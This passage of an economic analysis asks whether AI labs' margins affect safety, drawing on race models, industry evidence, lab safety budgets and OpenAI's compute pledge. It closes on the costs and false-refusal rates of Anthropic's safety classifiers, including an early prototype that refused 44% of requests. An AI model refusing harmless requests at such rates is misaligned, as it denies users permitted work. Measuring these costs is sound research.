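| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, since a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

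Nothing in the model is a price, a cost or a margin, but profits fit into it easily. Suppose each lab has a business worth K that it keeps whoever wins, the winner gets an extra P, and a disaster destroys both. Rescaling these payoffs to run from 0 to 1 gives

e = P / (K + P)

A lab with a $10 billion business and a $10 billion prize to race for has e = 0.5, while a lab with the same prize and no business has e = 1. In the two-team race without information, the risk is zero at e = 0.5 and 50% at e = 1. But if higher margins double both K and P, e stays the same, so on this reading the share of a lab's profit that depends on winning matters and the level of its margins doesn't.

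### Races with profits

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds that distinction into a model of AI labs. Each of N labs chooses how much of its computing goes into research. If no catastrophe happens, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this. The prize's share of the total is π = Π / (Π + N × B), and a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least

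N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds.

With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a racing lab's threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%. A racing lab's threshold falls to 4.5% if the prize's share is a quarter and rises to 12% if the share is three quarters. Gan calculates catastrophe probabilities of 49%, 75% and 81% for shares of a quarter, a half and three quarters. Doubling both the prize and the value of the ordinary business changes nothing, as in the rescaled 2013 model. Doubling only the ordinary business lowers the threshold to about 5.8%.

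The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing into research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the threshold is only 1.7%. Gan also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race, so margins can affect the results only through what a lab expects to earn afterwards.

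Profits arrive throughout the race in the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up, and in between either outcome is possible. Multiplying every profit by the same number would not change what the firms do, so a uniformly thin margin has no effect here either. What matters is how fast profits grow with capability. From a tie at the edge of safety, pacing is better for both firms if the effective yearly hazard of racing is at least

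(1 − g) × yearly profit growth when both firms race

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and g is one half, that hazard is 5% a year. Faster profit growth raises it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model lacks this effect because each team chooses its level of safety only once, so there is no later response for secrecy to delay. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, which is closer to the 2026 model.

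Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a bigger disaster doesn't make labs more careful when all of them would suffer equally. Suppose deploying first is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each lab loses 100, whoever deploys. Deploying is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and waiting is worth −20, so a lab deploys even though it expects a loss. If each lab would lose 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −190 and −200, and deploying is still better by 10, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same either way. A penalty on only the deploying lab would make deploying less attractive, as would a rule for sharing the prize, which reduces the 10. Tan acknowledges that nobody could enforce a penalty after an existential disaster, but thinks the prospect of one could still deter a lab beforehand.

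Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because rivals behave differently in the two models. If a lab waits in Tan's model, its rival deploys anyway, so waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the rival may wait too. A lab's beliefs about its rivals could therefore matter more than its margin.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of races between states, argues that better safety technology doesn't always help. Suppose a cautious version of a technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a powerful version has a 30% chance, so both sides use the cautious one. Research that cuts the 30% to 15% could persuade them to switch, which would triple the danger from 5% to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. Safety research increases the danger only if it changes which version people use. A hostile rival that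 is not far behind is also willing to cut corners to catch up, while one with little chance of winning holds back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

### Customers who pay for safety

These race models are mostly about catastrophes, but most failures of AI products are smaller, and customers can punish them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the market, liability law and regulation as the usual reasons companies make safe products. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They see all three incentives as weaker in AI,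 because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

They also doubt that the race has a finish line. Companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, in which case the pressure to trade safety for speed lasts as long as the contest is close and is weaker for a leader with a large lead.

Even when customers value safety, a lab may not be able to charge them its full value. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to competing businesses and bargains with each over the fee. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, so safer AI is worth more to them. Suppose $10 million of safety work would save the customers $15 million. The lab wouldn't do the work if it could raise its fees by only half the saving ($7.5 million), but it would if it had enough bargaining power to capture 80% ($12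 million). A lab with a high margin may have that power, which is a reason to expect it to take more care over ordinary faults. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks.

### Four ways a margin could matter

The simplest link between margins and racing is the one in the thin-margin argument, that thin margins leave a lab little slack. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large reserves, so this would matter mainly if investors stopped providing money. A lab with more slack could also spend it on speed. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every firm more resources always brings human-level AI closer, but it makes a disaster more likely only when the number of firms is above a critical level. With fewer competitors, extra resources may improve safety, according to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026).

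Margins can also shrink because chips become more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that among similar developers, more expensive computing increases safety only if performance scales faster than safety does. They also find that making a careful lab richer does not always make the race safer. Subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often reduces safety.

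A lab can also have spare money but no spare chips. If its chips are all busy, moving $1 million of computing from customers to safety research costs it $1 million / (1 − serving margin) in sales. That is $2.5 million at a 60% margin but $1.25 million at 20%. A high serving margin therefore makes safety research easier to fund but more expensive in lost sales. The lab could take chips from its capability researchers instead, but that would delay its next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, estimates that taking the chips from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period studied. The estimate depends on the same assumed scenario as the racing model.

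A second mechanism is that a profitable lab has more to lose. Banking economists use the term "charter value" for the future profits a bank would lose if it failed. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of earning a bank $1 billion and a 10% chance of ruining it. The gamble gains the bank $0.4 billion on average if its future profits are worth $5 billion, but loses it $1.1 billion on average if they are worth $20 billion, in which case the bank should refuse. By the same reasoning, a price war that wipes out a lab's future profits could make the lab reckless.

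The current margin is a poor measure of what a lab has to lose, though. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion soon after a quarter with an operating margin of −3%, so nearly all of its value comes from future profits. Much of that value may depend on keeping up with the leading labs. Unlike a bank, which can usually keep its charter by being careful, a lab could lose its future profits by moving too slowly as well as by causing an accident.

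Limited liability weakens the fear of loss further, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed this "judgment proof" problem in the 1980s. Suppose a lab worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm. A precaution that makes the accident one percentage point less likely saves the victims $1 billion on average but saves the lab only $100 million, so the lab wouldn't pay $200 million for it. Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but that frontier companies neglect research on catastrophic ones.

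Limited liability can occasionally have the opposite effect. If an accident bankrupts a lab, its remaining money goes to the victims, so the owners are no worse off for having spent some of it on safety beforehand. With a 20% chance of such a bankruptcy, a dollar of precautions costs the owners only 80 cents on average. Precautions are therefore cheaper for a financially weak company than for a secure one, though the difference is small unless bankruptcy is fairly likely.

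The fat-margin argument rests on the prize, which works in the opposite direction from the fear of loss. The size of the prize depends on the margin a lab expects after winning, which may differ from today's. If the lab expects rivals to catch up within months and force prices down, the prize is small even when current margins are high. Sharing the prize also reduces the incentive to win. If the winner gets $10 billion and the loser nothing, winning is worth $10 billion more than losing. If the winner must give the loser 30%, they get $7 billion and $3 billion, and the difference falls to $4 billion.

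Kenneth Arrow described the last mechanism in 1962: a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already has. If a lab earns $2 billion from its current model and would earn $5 billion from a new one, it gains $3 billion by releasing the new model, while a newcomer with the same model gains the full $5 billion. High current margins should therefore make an established lab slower to replace its own product.

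This reluctance disappears if a rival is about to release the better model. The lab then loses its $2 billion whether or not it releases, so its gain from releasing first is $5 billion, the same as the newcomer's. Frontier labs seem closer to this position. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it doesn't hold new models back for long to protect old ones. A price war also weakens the reluctance. If it cuts profit on the current model from $2 billion to $0.5 billion, but a clearly better model would still earn $5 billion, the gain from releasing rises from $3 billion to $4.5 billion.

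### One lab's choice of safety

A small formula can combine these forces. Let P be the extra profit from winning, C the profit from the current business, which a disaster would destroy, and L the damages the lab would have to pay. All three cover the same few years. Safety s again runs from 0 to 1. Going from no safety to complete safety lowers the lab's chance of winning by a, and the chance of a disaster is d × (1 − s)², so the first precautions help most. The expected cost to the lab is

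a × s × P + d × (1 − s)² × (C + L)

The first part is the profit it gives up by being slower, and the second is what it expects to lose in a disaster. A little more safety adds a × P to the first part and takes 2d × (1 − s) × (C + L) off the second. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

s = 1 − (a × P) / (2d × (C + L))

or no safety at all if the result is negative.

Suppose complete safety lowers the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the chance of a disaster without precautions is 10%. Then a / 2d equals 1, and s is 1 − P / (C + L). The lab's current business has $20 billion of revenue at a 50% margin, so C is $10 billion. The prize is another $20 billion of revenue at the same margin, so P is also $10 billion. Damages, L, would be $10 billion. The table shows what happens when margins halve to 25%.

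| Change | P ($ billion) | C ($ billion) | L ($ billion) | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 2.5% |
| Margin halves on current products only | 10 | 5 | 10 | 33% | 4.4% |
| Expected margin halves on the prize only | 5 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 0.6% |
| Both margins halve | 5 | 5 | 10 | 67% | 1.1% |
| Both halve, and the lab can pay only half the damages | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5% |
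| Both halve, and the lab can't afford safety above 40% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40% | 3.6% |

A lower margin increases safety if it shrinks the prize by a larger percentage than it shrinks the loss from a disaster, and reduces safety if the reverse is true. The most dangerous case in the table is the second row, a price war that a lab expects to escape by releasing something better. The third row describes a lab that earns well today but expects AI to become a cheap commodity whoever wins, and both this lab and the one in the second row would report that they were worried about margins.

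Arrow's effect lowers the prize, P. If the new model would replace $4 billion of the profit from current products, the prize shrinks to $6 billion and safety rises from 50% to 70%. If a rival would take that $4 billion anyway, the prize is still $10 billion. The formula leaves out that a disaster would also end the lab's chance of winning. Including this would weaken the effect of a larger prize on safety but not reverse it.

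The formula also holds rivals' behaviour fixed, but rivals might respond to a more careful lab by slowing down or by pressing their advantage. In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab almost stops capability research, the other two still devote 35% of their computing to it, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would have fallen to 6% if all three had slowed as much as the first.

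## What other industries show about finances and safety

In theory, a fall in margins could make a company more careful or less careful. Economists have compared finances with safety records in airlines, factories, mines and hospitals, which have been through many such falls. A simple comparison of rich and poor companies is weak evidence, because bad management can cause both losses and accidents. The better studies follow the same company or workplace over time, or use an outside event that gave money to some companies and not to others.

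### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins a year earlier. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. Rose accounted for flight length, experience and routes, but the estimate is imprecise because accidents are so rare. Its 95% interval runs from a 15% decrease in accidents to a slight increase.

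The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. That counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both profits and safety.

The effect seems to come mostly from small airlines. Rose also had data for 1981 to 1986 on incidents, which are hazards that cause no serious injury or damage. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines and 2% to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At the largest airlines, margins had no clear effect on accidents, and reported incidents rose with profits. Incident counts depend partly on how willing an airline is to report them, so the accident figures are more reliable.

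Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, may have watched them more closely. The first explanation predicts that finances have a small effect on safety at the leading AI labs, because those labs have large reserves. The second predicts a larger effect, because no regulator inspects the labs as the FAA inspects airlines.

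Later work suggests that debt affects airline safety mainly in extreme cases. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites a 1997 study in which debt affected accidents only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets, and a 2013 study in which airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and arrived late more often. It is less clear which precautions airlines cut when money is short. Rose suggests maintenance, training and newer aircraft, but had no adequate data on them.

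A study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Rose modeled safety as changing steadily with profit, so that model could not have shown a peak in accidents near the goal. If the peak is real, an airline just short of its goal may be more dangerous than one far below it.

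### Companies that gained or lost cash

Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the next year. Debt in later years did not predict injuries in earlier ones, so the injuries probably weren't causing the debt. The amount of cash a company held or earned had no clear link with injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

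They then looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they matched the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how injuries changed. The table shows the implied effect of a large change in yearly cash flow, equal to 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Implied effect on injuries | Main weakness |
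|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer | Assumes companies could spend all those profits at home |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil sites of oil companies | 8.4% fewer when prices rose | Only 19 companies |

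The 11.9% doesn't match the estimate in the paper's text, which works out to 9.3%. The paper also scales all three figures up from smaller changes. After the tax holiday, for example, injuries at the affected workplaces fell by about 2.4% relative to the average. Still, the three events affected different companies, so it is unlikely that some other cause produced the same pattern each time.

*Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) has a cleaner design. It compares hospitals that borrowed from stress-tested banks with other hospitals between 2010 and 2016. The US Federal Reserve began the stress tests after the financial crisis to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Tested banks often cut back on risky loans, including loans to hospitals. The Federal Reserve chose the banks by size, so the choice had nothing to do with how well their hospital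 customers treated patients.

The affected hospitals responded by raising their revenue from patients by 5.7%. Each bed took 2.35 more patients a year, but the hospitals did not add doctors to match. On five of six measures, staff failed to give the right treatment 14% to 22% more often than average. Together, the affected hospitals had an estimated 1,495 more readmissions and 859 more deaths from pneumonia a year. Sicker patients can't easily explain this, because the hospitals were admitting more people with mild conditions and the estimates are adjusted for risk. The effects were stronger at hospitals with little cash of their own.

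This is an example of the thin-margin argument, except that the hospitals did not become less profitable. They protected their finances by working faster, which harmed patients.

### When demand is high

When the price of a company's product rises, the company takes in more cash, but it also gives up more revenue for each hour spent on safety instead of production. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated the two effects using US metal mines. They matched quarterly world prices for 16 metal commodities with the mines' safety records from 1983 to 2015. A single mine has little influence on the world price, so price changes work almost like an experiment.

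When a metal's price rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker at the mines producing it rose by 0.15% in the next quarter. If the relationship holds for large changes, doubling the price would mean about 11% more injuries per worker. Safety violations rose by 0.13%, including some that inspectors blamed on serious employer negligence, so tired or inexperienced workers can't be the whole explanation. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also rose.

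Charles and colleagues then looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If a company has a gold mine and a copper mine, a rise in the copper price gives it more cash to spend at the gold mine without making the gold more valuable. Injuries fell at the mines whose own metal had not risen in price. Extra cash therefore made mines safer, but high demand made them more dangerous, and demand had the stronger effect.

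### Forecasts and shareholders

A company's share price can fall sharply when it misses a profit forecast by a tiny amount. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed one by a cent. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel describe their study of companies that exactly met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Many of these companies would have fallen slightly short if they hadn't found a little extra profit. Their injury rate was about 12% higher than that of other companies.

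UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 workers at companies that had narrowly met their forecasts and 3.69 at the rest, and estimates of the difference ranged from 5% to 15%. Among the companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending or got more output from each worker. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so the study could not show directly that these companies had cut it. The study also could not observe pressure to meet forecasts, and companies that narrowly missed theirs may have been under as much pressure but were counted in the comparison group.

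A private equity buyout takes a company off the stock market, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that after US buyouts between 1997 and 2007, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces, starting in the second year. Injuries fell even though the added debt, by itself, should have raised them. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so the new owners were probably not just hiding injuries.

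Debt may still have done some harm, since injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more borrowing, but something else evidently outweighed it. Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the core business. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, or whose shareholders had traded often. Relief from short-term market pressure could explain this, but the researchers call that explanation speculative. Private equity firms may also prefer to buy companies that are easy to improve, which could account for some of the decline in injuries.

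Coal mines provide evidence on the opposite move, from private to public markets. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed 4,257 US mines, some of which came to be owned by stock market investors when a listed company bought them or their owner went public. Output per hour then rose by 13.2%. Violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those most likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose about four-fold relative to the sample average, but they are rare enough that this figure deserves less weight than the one for violations.

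The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry argue that shareholders find it hard to tell bad luck from bad management in such years, so managers take risks to improve their results. This doesn't contradict the finding that metal mines are more dangerous when prices are high, because Gilje and Wittry measured the gap between listed and private owners. The study's main weakness is that mines don't become listed at random, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever public.

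### Which findings apply to AI labs

Thin margins should affect the labs less than they affected the organizations in these studies, because the labs have reserves. Small airlines and cash-poor hospitals reacted most, while OpenAI and Anthropic could each pay for months of delay. The hospital study becomes more relevant if investors stop funding a lab. It also gives a reason not to rely on a company's stated purpose. Hospitals exist to treat patients, and many are non-profits, but losing credit still moved them towards profit at patients' expense. Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose may not protect it from the same pressure any better.

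In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic looked more like a mine in a boom, because it was short of chips rather than cash. The mining study suggests that care suffers most during booms. It also suggests that a price war could make labs safer on balance, because lower prices reduce the revenue a lab gives up by pausing, and this helps safety more than the loss of cash hurts it. But a mine can sell its copper at the world price whether or not another mine sold some first, so the study can't capture a lab's temptation to escape a price war by releasing a model early.

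Weaker regulation probably makes the effect larger at AI labs. When office closures and moves left US mine inspectors further away, listed companies' mines committed more violations and produced more coal per worker, while private companies' mines changed little. Labs face far less inspection than mines, so they have more freedom to cut precautions when money or time is short.

Insurance has a similar effect. Most US employers pay for workers' compensation insurance, which costs more if they have a poor safety record. Among companies that had just met their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with high premiums (UCLA Anderson Review). Companies that relied on government contracts also had fewer injuries, because government buyers check safety records. Labs don't have to buy comparable insurance against the harm their models cause. Large business customers could create some of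 the same pressure by refusing to buy from a careless lab, though they would mostly care about faults that affected them.

Injuries are also common enough for a factory manager to notice when cuts have gone too far. A lab that shortened its tests for catastrophic misuse might see no consequences for years. Rare dangers should therefore be easier to neglect. The coal study supports this, since the listed companies took more of the risks that seldom lead to an accident. Customers complain quickly about everyday faults, such as a coding agent that deletes files, so the effect should be smaller for those.

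The effect is also harder to detect when accidents are rare. Rose had 30 years of data and nearly 1,000 accidents, and still could not quite rule out that margins made no difference. A handful of labs will not produce that much evidence about catastrophes, so any future test will have to use something that can be observed more often, such as violations of a lab's own rules or the length of its testing periods.

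The last difference is who pays for the harm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the employer about $99,000, mostly through lost productivity and the higher wages that workers want for dangerous jobs. Limited liability would spare a lab most of the cost of a catastrophe, which should make the effect of financial pressure on safety larger. Evidence from pollution suggests it may not be much larger. A 2022 study described by UCLA Anderson Review found that companies close to their profit forecasts released 15% more toxins, about the same as the increase in injuries, even though much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company.

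These differences mostly suggest that financial pressure would affect a lab's handling of rare, severe risks more than it affects factory injuries, as long as the lab feels that pressure. The percentages don't carry over, so a 12% rise in cuts, falls and sprains is no basis for estimating how much more likely a dangerous model release would become.

### Quarterly reporting at an AI lab

Anthropic is now listed and must report its results every quarter, so the research on forecasts and ownership is directly relevant to it. The research suggests that the risk is greatest when a company is slightly short of its forecast near the end of a quarter, because a small shortcut can then be enough to meet it.

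For Anthropic, two cents a share is a lot of money. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so two cents each comes to roughly $360 million a quarter. Trimming a safety team would seldom save that much in three months. Moving a release date could have a bigger effect. Suppose a new model would raise daily sales by 10%. If Anthropic released it two weeks before the end of a 92-day quarter instead of just after, the quarter's revenue would rise by

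10% × 14 / 92 = 1.5%

That is about $260 million on the third quarter's revenue of $17.0 billion. Two weeks of extra testing would normally cost the same at any point in the quarter, but managers who wanted to meet a revenue forecast would have the most reason to avoid it at the end.

At first, Anthropic's results may be too unpredictable for this to matter much. SemiAnalysis' forecast for the third quarter missed both the operating result and the adjusted profit by more than $1 billion. When forecasts are that far off, a company can rarely get within two cents of one by adjusting its spending or release dates. The pressure should grow as analysts' forecasts become more accurate. Investors may also care more about growth than profit for several years, which would give a lab more reason to hurry a release than to cut its safety budget.

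OpenAI doesn't yet report its finances publicly, but its planned share sale puts it under similar pressure. Google DeepMind's parent company has reported quarterly for years, but it earns so much from other businesses that a two-week delay to one model would hardly change its results.

Disclosure might counteract some of the pressure. After a 2010 US law made listed mine owners include safety violations in their financial reports, their mines became safer and less productive, according to a 2017 study cited by Gilje and Wittry. The mine owners could copy the figures from government inspection records. AI labs have no equivalent records, so a similar rule for them would first have to define what counts as a violation and specify who records violations.

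## What labs spend on safety and what safeguards cost them

No frontier lab has published a safety budget that outsiders can check, so nobody can directly plot safety spending against margins. The public evidence consists of a few staff counts, one well-known pledge of compute for safety work, and fairly good measurements of how much some safeguards add to the cost of a token.

### Safety budgets

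OpenAI's leaked accounts give a single total for research and development, $19.2 billion in 2025, and don't list safety spending separately. Summaries of Anthropic's prospectus by Sacra and Lorica break out compute and infrastructure but give no safety figure either. Google DeepMind's parent company does not report the lab's spending separately.

The staff counts are too old to be much of a guide to 2026, and they depend on who is included. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the risks of very powerful AI and that roughly half had left. The same month, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible for its main safety and alignment teams.

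Even a lab that wanted to publish its safety budget would have to decide what to count. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research, including $0.2 billion on teams with "safety" in their name, $0.5 billion on testing and monitoring, and $1 billion on training the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which also improves the product. The lab could truthfully say that it spends 2%, 7% or 17% of its research budget on safety, depending on whether it counts the first item, the first two or all three.

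Compute is probably a larger safety expense than salaries. If a lab employed 300 safety researchers at $2 million a year each, including shares, they would cost $600 million a year, or less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Giving them 5% of Anthropic's compute would cost about $2 billion a year.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

The best-known public commitment came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to working out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It formed a team called Superalignment to work on the problem, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

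Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The same people said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%.

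The share of compute OpenAI promised depends heavily on how it is calculated. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, 20% of what it had in July 2023 would be 6.7% of its capacity a year later, 2.2% after two years and 0.7% after three. If OpenAI had also planned to spread the 20% evenly over four years, it had to give the team only 5% in the first year. So OpenAI didn't necessarily break its promise, as worded, by falling far short of 20% by May 2024. The refused requests are stronger evidence that the team was losing the competition for chips.

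That summer Sam Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The new version is more generous in that the amount grows with the company, but it is easier to meet because OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway, such as filtering ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, and 20% of that would be $2.1 billion. The company has not published a breakdown showing whether it spent close to that much.

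OpenAI has since closed two smaller teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, and moved staff to other work. The closures don't prove that safety spending fell, since the teams' members may do similar work elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI also promised $7.5 million for alignment research by outsiders, equal to 0.04% of its 2025 research spending.

### What a classifier adds to the cost of a token

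The cost of safeguards that run while a model is serving customers is easier to estimate than the cost of research. Anthropic uses classifiers that read requests and answers and block those that would help someone do things like make a chemical weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that two classifiers built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, one checking requests and the other checking answers, raised the inference cost of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7%. They took a random sample of real requests to Claude and applied an estimated cost to each input and output token, assuming an efficient setup. In a separate post, Anthropic put the cost of using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 25%.

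A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system with only 3.5% of the older system's overhead. If the older overhead was 23.7%, the new one is

3.5% × 23.7% = 0.8%

Most of the saving comes from not running a second model on every exchange. A probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model has already produced, checks each exchange and passes about 5.5% to a full classifier. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

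The 3.5% is plausible. Running the new full classifier on all traffic would cost about half as much as the whole older system, and 5.5% of a half is 2.75%. The 0.8% is less certain. The older system in this comparison checked answers with a smaller model than the one Sharma and colleagues used, so its overhead may have been below 23.7%, which would put the new overhead below 0.8%. All of these figures come from Anthropic's staff, including Leike, who moved there from OpenAI and is an author of both papers.

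Separate classifiers can also cost more to run than you would expect from their size. *Exstill* (2026), a report on chip design, includes a test in which a model one-sixteenth the size of another generated tokens only about three times as fast on the same NVIDIA chip. The test served one user at a time, and a classifier mostly processes input rather than generating output, so the extra cost is probably smaller in a busy service.

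If m is the serving margin without a safeguard and o is the safeguard's overhead, then

serving margin with the safeguard = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 + o)

A lab that spends 40 cents on compute per dollar of sales spends 49.5 cents with the older classifiers, so its margin falls from 60% to 50.5%. For comparison, the table includes a third safeguard, ECSO, which has the model review its own answer and sometimes write a new one. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a query with ECSO typically costs 1.1 to 2.3 times as much as one without it, and about 1.4 times as much on the median model tested.

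| Serving margin without the safeguard | New classifiers (0.8%) | Older classifiers (23.7%) | ECSO (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72% |
| 60% | 59.7% | 50.5% | 44% |
| 20% | 19.3% | 1.0% | −12% |

An expensive safeguard takes a larger share of a low-margin lab's revenue, because the lab already spends more of that revenue on compute. The older classifiers would take less than 5 percentage points off an 80% margin but would use up almost all of a 20% margin. This is a concrete form of the thin-margin argument, but the effect nearly disappears with the new classifiers.

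The newer classifiers could save a lot of money. If Anthropic used 60% of its third-quarter compute to serve customers, that compute cost $5.9 billion. Running the older classifiers on all that traffic would have added $1.4 billion, while the new ones would have added about $50 million. The saving is more than twice the company's operating loss for the quarter. Research on cheaper safeguards can therefore pay for itself, at least for a lab that would otherwise have run the expensive ones.

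When chips are scarce, the overhead from safeguards reduces sales. A lab with a fixed number of chips that adds 23.7% to the compute per answer can serve only 81% as many customers (1 / 1.237). With an overhead of 0.8%, the reduction is less than 1%.

### Wrongful refusals

Safeguards also block some harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and paid users and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. A version built the same way but with different rules refused about 1.74%, and an early prototype designed mainly for protection refused 44%, which would have made Claude very hard to sell.

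Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system and compare it with 0.38%, which overstates the improvement. A last-generation system that they ran themselves, with stricter limits on false alarms, refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system cuts that rate by about a third. Some of its refusals are also correct, so it wrongly refuses less than 0.05% of traffic.

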